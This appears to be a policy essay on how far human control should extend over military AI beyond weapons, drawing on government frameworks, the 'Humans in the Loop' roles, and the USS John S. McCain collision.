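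The importance of human control over a task depends partly on how its output is used. A forecast of how many brake pads staff cars will need probably affects only the garage. Grand-Clément leaves open how much human control tasks deemed "low risk" should have, and part of the difficulty is that someone has to decide which tasks those are. An official who classifies a program that estimates fuel needs as accounting software will call it low-risk, but one who knows that planners use it to rule out roads may not. The AutoPractices Project recommends considering how an error might pass down the chain of command, which would at least require the first official to ask who uses the estimate. Without that step, a task labelled low-risk may escape the scrutiny that would show whether the label is right.

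### What governments have accepted

Governments have adopted several texts on military AI in general. None is binding, and their scope and recommendations differ.

| Text | Scope | What it asks of states |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Autonomous weapons only | Keep people responsible; ensure that interaction between people and machines supports lawful use |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI in general | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses; train users; be able to switch systems off |
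| REAIM call to action, 2023 | Military AI in general | Ensure "human oversight of the use of AI systems" |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Military AI in general, with added wording on force | Maintain appropriate human involvement; take measures on human judgment and control over force |
| REAIM recommendations, 2026 | Military AI in general | Assess risks in more detail |
| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | Military AI, mainly outside autonomous weapons | Submit views for a UN report |
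| Resolution 80/58, 2025 | Military AI in general | Discuss that report in Geneva |
| Draft resolution, October 2026 | Military AI in general | Hold a "structured dialogue" |

REAIM is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands began in 2023. The Political Declaration is an American text from the same year. The passage Bode quotes from it asks states to ensure that senior officials "effectively and appropriately" supervise how armed forces build and field military AI. The full clause limits this to high-consequence applications, which include weapons and other uses. It would not cover a program for office chairs, but it might cover the pump program.

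Other clauses in the declaration apply more widely and come close to the AutoPractices definition. States should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. States should also be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A supply planner could cite these clauses to ask for better training or an off switch, although the declaration gives her no way to enforce them. It gives her less support in asking for enough time to decide.

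These texts mostly use "control" when discussing the use of force. The clearest example is the 2024 blueprint, which calls for appropriate human involvement in all military AI and adds judgment and control for the use of force. Governments have thus accepted that people should have some part in every military use of AI, but they have given few details of what that part is outside weapons.

The AutoPractices Project goes further and describes a sufficient level of human agency as a recognised principle across such initiatives, citing the preprint on control and agency among its sources. In her paper on emerging norms, Bode had read much the same evidence as support for a norm of human control over force, though the wording she quotes is about interaction and oversight. "Agency" is the scholars' interpretation of these texts, so a government that signed one of them has not clearly promised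 everything in the AutoPractices definition.

Support from the most powerful states has also weakened. Only 35 of 80 participating states signed the recommendations of the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. By another count, 85 states took part. The United States and China reportedly did not sign. The United States, which wrote the 2023 declaration, is now among the main opponents of a UN process on the same subject. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that it and Russia opposed the 2025 UN resolution on military AI when a General Assembly committee voted on it that November.

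That process has so far produced reports and meetings. Resolution 79/239 led to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), in which the Secretary-General summarised states' submitted views and listed proposals for rules. It was the first such report, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin. Resolution 80/58 arranged for states to discuss the Secretary-General's conclusions, existing proposals and next steps, and asked the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs for a factual summary afterwards. The paragraph that set up the talks gave states no mandate to negotiate rules.

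Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that states and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 to discuss military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, but that this would be hard because there are already many initiatives and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

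On 30 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a third resolution with the support of 171 states (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). It provides for the "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. The full Assembly votes after the committee. That year's resolution on autonomous weapons had the support of 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The resolution on the wider subject had slightly more support, perhaps because a dialogue does not bind states to specific commitments.

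### Whether anyone could violate it

Critics could fairly object that "agency" is so loose a term that an armed force could describe almost any arrangement as preserving it. Requiring it everywhere would then change very little. Bode concedes that philosophers understand the concept in many different ways. Her working definition is a socially shaped capacity to act, together with choices guided by reason. The DILEMA researchers associate agency with reasoning, perception, setting goals and making decisions. It is hard to think of a planner who would not fit both descriptions.

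The AutoPractices definition is better because one can check it against facts. The planner with 400 recommendations in a four-hour morning has 36 seconds for each. If one in twenty needs a five-minute call to a squadron, the 20 calls take 100 minutes and leave her about 22 seconds for each of the others, which may be enough for routine parts. If one in four needs a call, the calls alone would take more than eight hours. She then cannot decide "in a timely manner", and her superiors have violated the standard regardless of their written policies. Testers could check the definition's other two parts by planting a few wrong recommendations to see whether planners notice, and by following some refusals to see whether the truck stays in the yard.

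The wording is still loose, and the armed force that bought the software will usually decide how much a person can "reasonably" foresee and which actions are "suitable". The American directive on weapons has the same problem with "appropriate" judgment. DiNapoli answers that negligence law manages well with the "reasonable person". That argument is weaker here because courts defined the phrase over many cases, and a depot's ordering software will rarely come before a judge. An armed force that wanted to preserve human agency would have to write down its own figures for each program, such as how long a check takes and what share of planted errors planners should catch.

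A rule based on this view would also have to specify whose agency counts. The AutoPractices Project applies its definition of agency to groups of people across the life cycle as well as to users. An engineer may understand what the pump program misses, while the planner has time to think and only the depot commander can stop a transfer. Together they have all three parts of agency, but the wrong shipment can still go out if they never talk to one another. A workable rule would require an identifiable person or team to have all three parts for each kind of decision, or at least a dependable way to pass information between those who have them. The toolkit emphasises feedback between stages to address this problem, but feedback is hard to sustain in an organisation where people change posts every few years.

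Bode's spectrum of distributed agency describes well how people and software share a task, but it works poorly as a limit. It does not mark the point at which people have too little agency, which makes a violation harder to identify. An official might even use it to blame a bad decision partly on the machine. The 2019 guiding principles rule that out for weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and any demand for human agency in supply or personnel work would need the same rule.

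Keeping human agency in every use of AI takes no extra work in some cases. An officer using a program that searches policy documents already has all three parts of agency, because she can open the document, read it and ignore the search result. Keeping agency takes more work when the software's errors are hard to see or take effect quickly. The AutoPractices Project recommends more human intervention where the risks are higher.

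## The view that human involvement should rise with the possible harm

A middle view, between requiring human control only over the use of force and preserving human agency everywhere, makes the required human involvement depend almost entirely on risk. Everyone who builds or uses military AI would have a general duty to do so responsibly, and the harm an error could cause would determine how much more they must do. A clerk could let a program order printer paper for months and just glance at the bills, but a program that clears aircraft to fly would need a qualified person's decision before the flight. Weapons would need close control because they can do so much harm, and so would any software that could do as much.

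The view concerns the kind of human involvement as well as the amount. If a system has to act within seconds, asking somebody to approve each action may achieve little. People might do more good by testing the system more thoroughly beforehand and limiting where it operates. Officials have supplied most of the detail, through general principles and, in some countries, schemes that sort uses of AI into classes and attach duties to each.

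### General principles for every use

In February 2020, the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for combat and non-combat uses of AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and take responsibility for the systems they build and use. They must also reduce unintended bias, understand the technology well enough to audit it, test each system for clearly defined uses, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

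NATO followed in October 2021 with six principles of responsible use. These are largely similar but add that AI must comply with national and international law. The alliance kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024.

Neither list sorts uses into classes. The same sentence about judgment and care applies to a planner ordering oil filters and an officer drafting an invasion plan, and only the word "appropriate" suggests that the officer should use more of both.

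The American principles are still in place. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described them as the basis of the Pentagon's approach, called Responsible AI. But the term has partly changed its meaning, because the GAO reported that under the January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI requires models whose makers do not restrict lawful military use.

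In 2021, the Pentagon set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said of that text, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of 378 reported uses are too few to show how common the problem is.

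### The American Framework of October 2024

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) assigned duties by class:

- Agencies could not use AI for certain purposes, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. Some of these prohibitions were conditional. AI could estimate civilian casualties before an attack only after rigorous testing and under the oversight of trained personnel responsible for the estimates.
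- A use was high-impact if the output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks, for example to national security, civil rights or safety. Agencies had to presume that some activities were high-impact, including labelling a person a suspected terrorist to inform decisions about their liberty.
- A separate class covered AI that significantly affects federal personnel, including service members, and carried extra duties towards them.
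- For all other uses, the White House only encouraged agencies to follow the same practices.

Directive 3000.09 still governed weapons. But the strictest class included estimating civilian harm, which counts as an upstream task because it is one of the 18 tasks on Grand-Clément's map.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to compare its benefits with its risks, and drop it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It had to check the data, test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, get an evaluation from someone outside the development team. Operators needed training in the system's limits and likely failures, and the agency needed a way to counter overreliance. Someone had to be accountable for decisions based on AI. During use, the agency had to monitor the system, review it periodically and give staff a way to report faults. A chief AI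 officer could waive a practice for up to a year at a time, with written reasons.

These duties closely resemble what the AutoPractices Project recommends for the whole life cycle. The middle view and the agency view therefore require nearly the same things for the most dangerous software. They differ on the least dangerous software, for which the White House required almost nothing.

The Framework also covered only AI in national security systems. The statute that defines those systems generally excludes routine business applications and names logistics and personnel management as examples. An unclassified program that orders parts for a depot would therefore usually have come under the civilian government's AI rules. DiNapoli cites the Framework when he sets logistics aside. He is right that logistics is not on its high-impact list, but the general definition could cover a supply program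 that endangered lives.

The Framework almost certainly no longer applies. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded both National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden order that had required the Framework, and "associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He did not name the Framework, but it is hard to see what else the phrase would cover, since the Framework was written to carry out that order. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the old memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI "with ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect rights.

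NSPM-11 still requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllable means that people can monitor a system and correct it. The memorandum does not sort AI into classes. Trump also ordered a separate policy for national security systems, which does not seem to have appeared by its September deadline. He wants it to match the civilian rules where appropriate, and those rules still have a high-impact class, so the new policy may bring back some form of classification.

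The Pentagon already ties human involvement to possible harm in one area, AI-assisted software development. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must review all AI-generated code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### Britain and Australia

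Britain has extended the language of the weapons debate to all its military AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to every defence project that includes AI, "regardless of the application domain". The ministry bases its policy on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". The same principle therefore applies to a program that ranks fuel requests as to a weapon, though what people have to do depends on the context.

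The ministry declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems and has project teams carry out ethical risk assessments instead. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system does its job, not on what the job is, so a careful version of a program may comply when a careless one does not. This avoids crude labels, but an outsider who knows only what a program is for cannot tell how much human involvement it needs. The risk-assessment toolkit in the second part of the publication might explain how possible harm translates into duties, but the ministry has not released it.

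The UK Ministry of Defence also admits that in many ways the directive describes an "ideal end state", and it tells teams that cannot yet comply to plan how they will. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. The ministry still called the directive its principal policy framework for AI when it presented a later report on its senior officers for responsible AI.

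*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) sorts military AI into two groups by function. Warfighting functions are force application, force protection, force sustainment and situational understanding. Enterprise functions are personnel, enterprise logistics and business process improvement. The groups help officials see which laws and offices are involved. For example, workplace safety rules concern the part of the department that manages personnel, while defence lawyers review new weapons.

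These categories come from *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report by Australia's defence scientists whose tools include a checklist and a risk matrix. The categories do not measure harm. Forecasting engine parts would presumably count as force sustainment at a base near the front and as enterprise logistics at a depot at home, even if both used the same program. When Devitt and Copeland wrote, Australia had not adopted an AI governance framework for its defence organisation as a whole, though it may have done so since.

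### Sorting four programs

The table uses four measures of possible harm, with an invented error for each program.

| Program and error | Severity | Reversibility | People affected | Time to correct | Human duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts forecast: too few oil filters for lorries | Low | High; the depot can reorder | One transport unit | Weeks | Set order limits; check unusual orders and totals |
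| Aircraft fitness prediction: a worn gearbox rated fit | Very high; the crew may die | None after a crash | One crew, or many if the same error affects the fleet | Hours or days, until the next flight | Decide with other evidence before each release; be able to ground the aircraft |
| Draft operation plan: an inhabited district listed as empty | Very high | Low once troops move | Thousands of soldiers and residents | Days before the order, perhaps minutes after it | Check the assumptions; keep time to rewrite the plan |
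| Recruit score: a suitable applicant placed below the cut-off | Moderate; she may lose a career | High if she finds out, otherwise low | Thousands of applicants a year | Months, if anybody notices | Review contested scores; check results across groups |

The measures require different duties, so adding them into one score would lose information. If an error can't be reversed, someone has to check the output before anyone acts on it. When a program affects thousands of people slightly, someone has to study its results as a whole, because single cases will look unremarkable. If there is little time to correct an error, the person on the spot needs the authority to stop the process.

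Under the White House definitions, the oil-filter forecast would have been outside the high-impact class, so officials would only have been encouraged to take precautions. The class of the fitness prediction would have depended on how the squadron used it. If mechanics release a helicopter because the program raised no alarm, the prediction is a principal basis for their decision. It may not be if they inspect the gearbox on a fixed schedule anyway. The duty to check should also cover parts that the program passes as healthy. Staff who look only at flagged parts will not find the faults it missed, and those faults can kill a crew, whereas a false alarm only leads to an unneeded inspection.

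The draft plan would very likely have been high-impact because it could endanger lives. If the program also estimated civilian casualties, that function would have been allowed only with rigorous testing and trained overseers. How the recruit score is treated depends heavily on the policy's wording. The definition of the personnel class mentions service members, civilian employees and people with an offer of employment, but an applicant whom the score screens out never gets an offer. A separate presumption about hiring decisions would have covered her.

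### Who assigns the class

Under the Framework, each agency classified its own uses of AI. An office that wants a program quickly has a reason to choose the lower class, and the White House required an independent evaluation only for uses that the agency had already classified as high-impact or as affecting personnel.

The phrase "principal basis" makes the problem worse. An official can have someone sign off on every output and then argue that the decision rests mainly on that person's judgment. The use then moves to a lower class, where testing and training are no longer mandatory, although the person may be signing without reading. A scheme intended to put human involvement where it matters could therefore encourage officials to add token sign-offs.

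FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency, said in August 2026 that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. If nobody reads an applicant's file, however, there may be little difference for that applicant between AI that supports the evaluation and AI that decides it.

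The Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight of high-impact AI uses but has allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement of its AI directive, including prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticized the change in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, saying, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Waivers must still comply with the law and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

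Supporters of the middle view can point to lists of presumed high-impact uses, which take some of the choice away from the agency. They could also propose giving the decision to someone outside the program office. Each major organisation in Britain's Ministry of Defence has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's AI principles, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. But that officer still works for the organisation that wants the software, and may start from the supplier's own rating. One supplier, NOVA (2026), rates its product "moderate" in the compliance documents it wrote for JSP 936.

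Outside reviewers also cost money. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and 29 of the department's 64 planned responsible AI efforts were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

Any rule about human control requires someone to classify systems. Even people who want human control only for the use of force have to decide whether software that finds targets is part of the weapon. But under a scheme that covers all military software, officials would have to make far more of these decisions, most of them about programs that few outsiders will ever hear of.

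### When one program feeds another

Suppose a planning program uses the parts forecast for a helicopter fleet to calculate how many helicopters will be fit to fly on Thursday, then plans an evacuation using 18 of them. A late delivery of seals could now strand troops. The forecasting program has not changed, but an error in it can do far more harm.

Agencies under the Framework had to review each planned use, so connecting the two programs should have prompted a new decision, but only if someone reported the connection. Periodic reviews might have found it later, but they were mandatory for high-impact and personnel uses, not for the ordinary forecast. FedScoop quotes Bowman on a similar danger at Homeland Security, where one office may adopt a model that another tested and reviewed for a different mission. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's new software instruction also makes reusing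 existing code the default. Reuse saves time, but programs are then more likely to be used in settings that their first reviewers never considered.

The UK Ministry of Defence partly allows for this, because teams can achieve human control through the wider "system of systems" and not only in one program. Its guidance for practitioners also treats risks and obligations as changing over a system's life, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

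A scheme could give each program the class of the most dangerous use of its output. But nearly everything an army counts is used in some plan, so fuel, food and staffing software would all rise to the top class, and the middle view would be hard to tell apart from the agency view. A narrower rule would depend on whether an error in the forecast could change the decision. To check this, staff could lower the forecast number of available helicopters from 18 to 15 and run the planning program again. If it recommends a different plan, someone should verify the forecast before the commander relies on it. Otherwise, the forecast can probably keep its low class. This test only works for inputs that somebody thinks to vary.

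### When small errors add up

Errors that are each too small to justify a check can together do serious harm. Suppose each helicopter due for service needs 20 different parts, and the depot has each part in stock 99 percent of the time. If shortages are independent of one another, all 20 parts are available about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). If the forecasts get slightly worse and each part is in stock 98 percent of the time, that figure falls to about 67 percent. On average, 33 of every 100 helicopters would then have to wait for a part, up from 18. A planner who checked the forecasts one at a time would probably not notice a problem.

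The best reply is to classify the whole program and make someone responsible for its totals. An officer who counts the helicopters waiting for parts each month could spot the decline without reading any forecasts. This is more useful than approving every order and takes less work. It requires monitoring after the program enters service, which the White House left optional for low-impact uses. KJZZ reported that, among the ten projects the GAO surveyed, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs. The general duty would therefore have to include some monitoring in every class.

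Monitoring totals works less well for scoring recruits than for supplying parts. A depot can count the helicopters waiting for parts, but an army rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

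## What human control is for, and which weapons principles carry over

The three positions differ first on the purpose of human control. If it is meant to keep machines from deciding to kill, it has little to do with spare parts, but if it is meant to catch mistakes, it matters wherever a mistake does harm. Armed forces often promise "human oversight" without saying what the person is supposed to achieve, which makes it hard to judge later whether that person succeeded.

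### Nine roles for a person in an automated decision

Three American law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision:

- **Corrective:** she improves the result by catching errors, adapting a general answer to an unusual case or countering bias.
- **Resilience:** she takes over, or shuts the system down, when it fails.
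- **Justificatory:** she gives reasons, so that the people affected can accept the decision or contest it.
- **Dignitary:** her involvement shows respect for the person whom the decision concerns.
- **Accountability:** she is liable, or at least open to blame, if things go wrong.
- **Stand-in:** her presence is proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not she has any effect.
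- **Friction:** she slows the process down.
- **Job-preserving:** she keeps her job. (Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role.)
- **Interface:** she helps other people use the system, for example by entering their data or explaining its results.

One person often has several of these roles. The main reason for naming them separately is that they require different powers. Someone who is supposed to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who has to justify a decision needs to see how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power.

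The weapons debate relies mostly on four of the roles. The conditions that Roff and Moyes set for human control (accurate information, time to judge and a chance to intervene) are what a person needs to correct an error or stop a failing weapon. The 2019 guiding principles require accountability, and the moral objection to machines that kill is about dignity. Justification and friction matter less, though a commander may have to explain an attack to investigators, and a slower decision leaves more time to notice a mistake. Nobody in the debate asks for stand-ins, although the operator with ten seconds to confirm a strike is probably one. Job preservation is not an official aim either, but Crootof and colleagues note that fighter pilots have resisted the idea that drones could replace them. They also warn that people defending their jobs tend to say they are there to correct errors. A supply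 planner may be right that only she can spot a bad forecast, but her commander should test that claim.

Correction, resilience and accountability are useful far beyond weapons. Dignity looks like the best reason for treating force as special, but it doesn't apply to every use of a weapon, and it does apply to some other software. Crootof and colleagues point out that an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision before an automated defence system shoots it down. An applicant whom software scores for an army career has some claim to one, even though no force is used against her. People who want human control only for the use of force can fairly reply that rejecting someone is not comparable to killing her. That difference supports stricter rules for killing, but it doesn't show that the applicant is owed nothing.

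### Human judgement on each decision

The advocacy group Article 36 asked for human control over every individual attack. One reason is that the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can change from one street to the next. Another is that many people believe anyone who may be killed is owed a human decision. Neither reason applies to an order for oil filters. The remaining reason for human control is to correct errors, and having a person check every case is only one way to do that.

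A civilian example suggests that such checks can reduce errors but cannot make up for a faulty system. Michigan used a program called MIDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. Without human involvement, it accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit later found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, as were 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of the reviewers' effect. The reviewers probably prevented a good deal of harm, but with so many reviewed accusations still wrong, the system needed repair more than it needed extra reviewers.

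Existing law does not say how much judgement is enough. In *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, Liivoja (2025) compared the 2019 guiding principles with six texts on military AI in general. He doubts that any of them clarifies what kind of human involvement the law requires, and suspects that no precise statement could be valid for every system. He thinks a lawyer can say only that people must exercise whatever control and judgement they need to meet their legal obligations. A parts forecast involves fewer such obligations than an air strike, so it usually requires less judgement.

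Outside weapons, then, this principle should apply to single decisions only where one wrong output could kill someone or seriously damage their prospects. Releasing an aircraft to fly is one such decision. For routine orders, people can use their judgement to set the limits within which the program works.

### Responsibility within a chain of command

A machine can't be punished or made to explain itself, so people have to answer for what it does. The law gives this principle particular weight for attacks, because states must prosecute grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people who are not or no longer fighting, and must suppress lesser violations. Liivoja separates responsibility, which means blame for a breach, from accountability, which is looser and may only require a person to explain and justify their actions. The reason for accountability also applies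 when there is no attack. A bad fuel forecast will rarely lead to a war crimes trial, but somebody should still have to explain why the trucks ran out of fuel.

The chain of command is less suitable for assigning responsibility for this software than for a weapon in battle. A company may have written the program, a purchasing office chosen it and a data team at another base prepared its inputs, and none of them takes orders from the commander who uses it. Investigators who follow the chain of command will tend to blame whoever last operated the software.

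Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents in automated systems, called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system may take the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation. Crootof and colleagues add that the operator also shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better placed to prevent the accident.

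### The *John S. McCain* collision

The 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the US destroyer *John S. McCain* is only a partial example, because the ship's steering system was conventional automation with touch-screen controls, not AI. The case is evidence about how armed forces assign blame when people and automated systems fail together, not about how often AI fails.

At 5:19 a.m. on 21 August, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while also working the throttles. He ordered the crew to move speed control to the sailor at the next station. They accidentally moved the steering there too. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although the ship could still be steered from the other station. The transfer had centred the rudder, which he had been holding slightly to the right, so the ship began to drift left. When the captain ordered a lower speed,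 the sailor at the throttles slowed only one of the two propeller shafts. For another 68 seconds, the other shaft kept turning at the rate for 20 knots and pushed the ship further left, into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. The ships collided at 5:24.

The US Navy's first public findings dealt mainly with the crew. Its *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, dated 23 October 2017, gave three causes: the crew lost track of the situation after making mistakes with the controls, broke the international rules for avoiding collisions, and did not know the steering and propulsion systems well enough. SAFETY4SEA quotes a Navy summary that blamed "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". Stars and Stripes reported that the Navy removed the captain and his second-in-command from their posts. The Navy also charged the captain with homicide, and he later pleaded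 guilty to the lesser offence of dereliction of duty.

The same US Navy report contains evidence that the problem went beyond the bridge. Several sailors on watch were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system and had too little training on this one. The senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand the procedure for transferring steering between stations. In the mode the ship was using, other stations could take over the steering through a drop-down menu. The report describes this under the heading "Training", although it is a feature of the design.

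Two years after the collision, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). The board determined that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The crew's mistakes contributed, as did steering in "backup manual mode", which removed a safeguard against transferring control by accident. A passage quoted by USNI Blog lists the design of the bridge system as one of the safety issues; the board thought the design had made errors more likely. One of the board's seven recommendations was that the Navy apply an established design standard when it modernised such controls.

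Drawing on an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, Crootof and colleagues put more blame on the technology. They write that the captain chose manual mode because the system had been prone to errors, and that he did not know he was giving up safeguards. The notice showing which station had the steering was too small for either helmsman to realise what had happened. According to ProPublica, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version, though after surveying its crews it later decided to replace the touch-screen throttles with physical ones.

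The captain, however, had rejected advice from three of his officers to post a more experienced team before the ship entered one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, so the Navy had good reason to hold him to account. The helmsman is a better example of a moral crumple zone, because his controls could pass to another station without his noticing and the Navy had not trained the crew to recognise this. The NTSB put most of the blame on the Navy as an organisation, so it is also wrong to contrast the two investigations as the Navy blaming people and the NTSB blaming a machine.

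For supply or maintenance software, the principle of responsibility should therefore cover more people than the user and her commander. An armed force could name in advance who answers for a program's design, purchase, data and daily use, and make sure each of them can change the part they answer for. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A planner with 36 seconds for each recommendation does not have the time, so superiors who blame her alone for a missed error are using her as a crumple zone.

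### Limits on time, place and task

An autonomous weapon that operates for a long time over a wide area is more likely to meet something its user did not foresee, such as a school bus on a road that was empty an hour earlier. Limits on where, when and against what it may operate reduce that risk. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* therefore treats control over the context as a way to make a weapon more predictable.

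Other software is also used in conditions that its designers did not foresee. A program that predicts gearbox failures from flights over temperate farmland may be much less accurate in a desert, where sand wears out parts faster, so a limit on where it is used would be useful. Such a limit would make little sense for a personality test, which does not become riskier when an applicant takes it in another city. The relevant limit for the test is on the task, because a test that an army checked for choosing infantry recruits may be a poor predictor of who would make a good air traffic controller.

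Several governments have already accepted limits on the tasks for which any military AI may be used. Liivoja notes that the American and NATO principles and the 2023 Political Declaration all call for explicit, well-defined uses. A time limit could be an expiry date, after which nobody may use a program until someone has checked it against recent data. This would add little burden for most software, and it would give officials a regular occasion to ask whether people have started using the program for something new.

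### Foreseeable behaviour

An attacker who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do cannot direct it at a lawful target or take precautions for civilians. The law of attack therefore depends heavily on weapons behaving foreseeably. Predictability comes up often in the Geneva talks, but none of the seven texts that Liivoja compares lists it as a separate principle. He thinks the drafters probably regarded it as part of reliability.

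The principle that a commander should have a good idea of what a weapon will strike has to change in one respect for other software. A planner uses a forecast because she does not know how many pumps the squadrons will need, so she cannot be expected to predict each output. She has to foresee how often the forecast will be wrong, in which direction, under what conditions, and what would follow from an error.

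The legal reason for human control can also apply outside attacks. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out detailed precautions for attacks and a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. In the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, "military operations" covers movements and other activities carried out with a view to combat. Using a program to route ammunition convoys through a town could therefore fall under this duty even if nobody fires a shot. Liivoja argues that personnel can hardly take constant care with a system if they don't understand how it might harm civilians, or if it is unreliable. This weakens the legal argument for limiting human control to attacks, at least for planning and transport near the fighting, but it gives little support for requiring human control over maintenance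 at a home base.

The law of armed conflict does not protect soldiers from their own side's faulty equipment, but human rights law may. Liivoja cites *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, a 2013 UK Supreme Court case that included claims by the families of British soldiers killed in lightly armoured vehicles in Iraq. The court allowed claims based on the right to life to go to trial but did not decide whether the ministry was at fault. Similar reasoning might apply to software that repeatedly passes worn gearboxes as safe. The armed force would then have a legal as well as a practical reason to know the software's error rate.

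### Power to stop the system

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive, which they can do only if they can stop the weapon. The American and NATO principles extend this idea to all military AI under the name "governability". Liivoja observes that this goes further than the law of armed conflict. A system that kept causing friendly fire might not break that law, but its operators would clearly need to be able to turn it off.

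The reason holds for nearly all military software, but switching it off is not always safe. If a depot has used automated ordering for years, turning the program off may stop supplies unless the staff still know how to order by hand. The *McCain* collision shows a similar danger, although the ship's system was not AI. The system's "backup manual mode" removed a safeguard that the crew needed, even though its name suggests more human control. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use its computer-assisted modes except in emergencies.

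An off switch should come with a fallback that staff have practised and a way to undo what the program has already done. Stopping a supply program does not bring back pumps it has already sent to the wrong depot. A weapon's effects are usually impossible to undo, so people debating control of weapons have had little reason to discuss this. For software that moves supplies or scores people, the ability to undo its actions may be the most useful form of control.

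### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers are supposed to review the weapon before the armed forces use it, asking, for example, whether it can be aimed at a specific military target and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. The article prescribes no procedure and does not oblige a state to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

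Lawyers disagree about whether "means or method of warfare" includes software that is not itself a weapon. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare from a Harvard University programme defines means of warfare narrowly, as weapons, weapon systems or platforms employed for attack. Software that recommends targets to an officer would fall outside this definition unless it counted as part of the weapon system.

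The broader reading relies on the word "method". The same manual defines methods of warfare as attacks and other activities designed to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity. If a headquarters adopts software that changes how it chooses what to bomb, it has arguably adopted a new method, even though its bombs are the same. This reading fits the article's purpose better, because a review of the bomb alone would miss a software fault that leads officers to bomb the wrong buildings.

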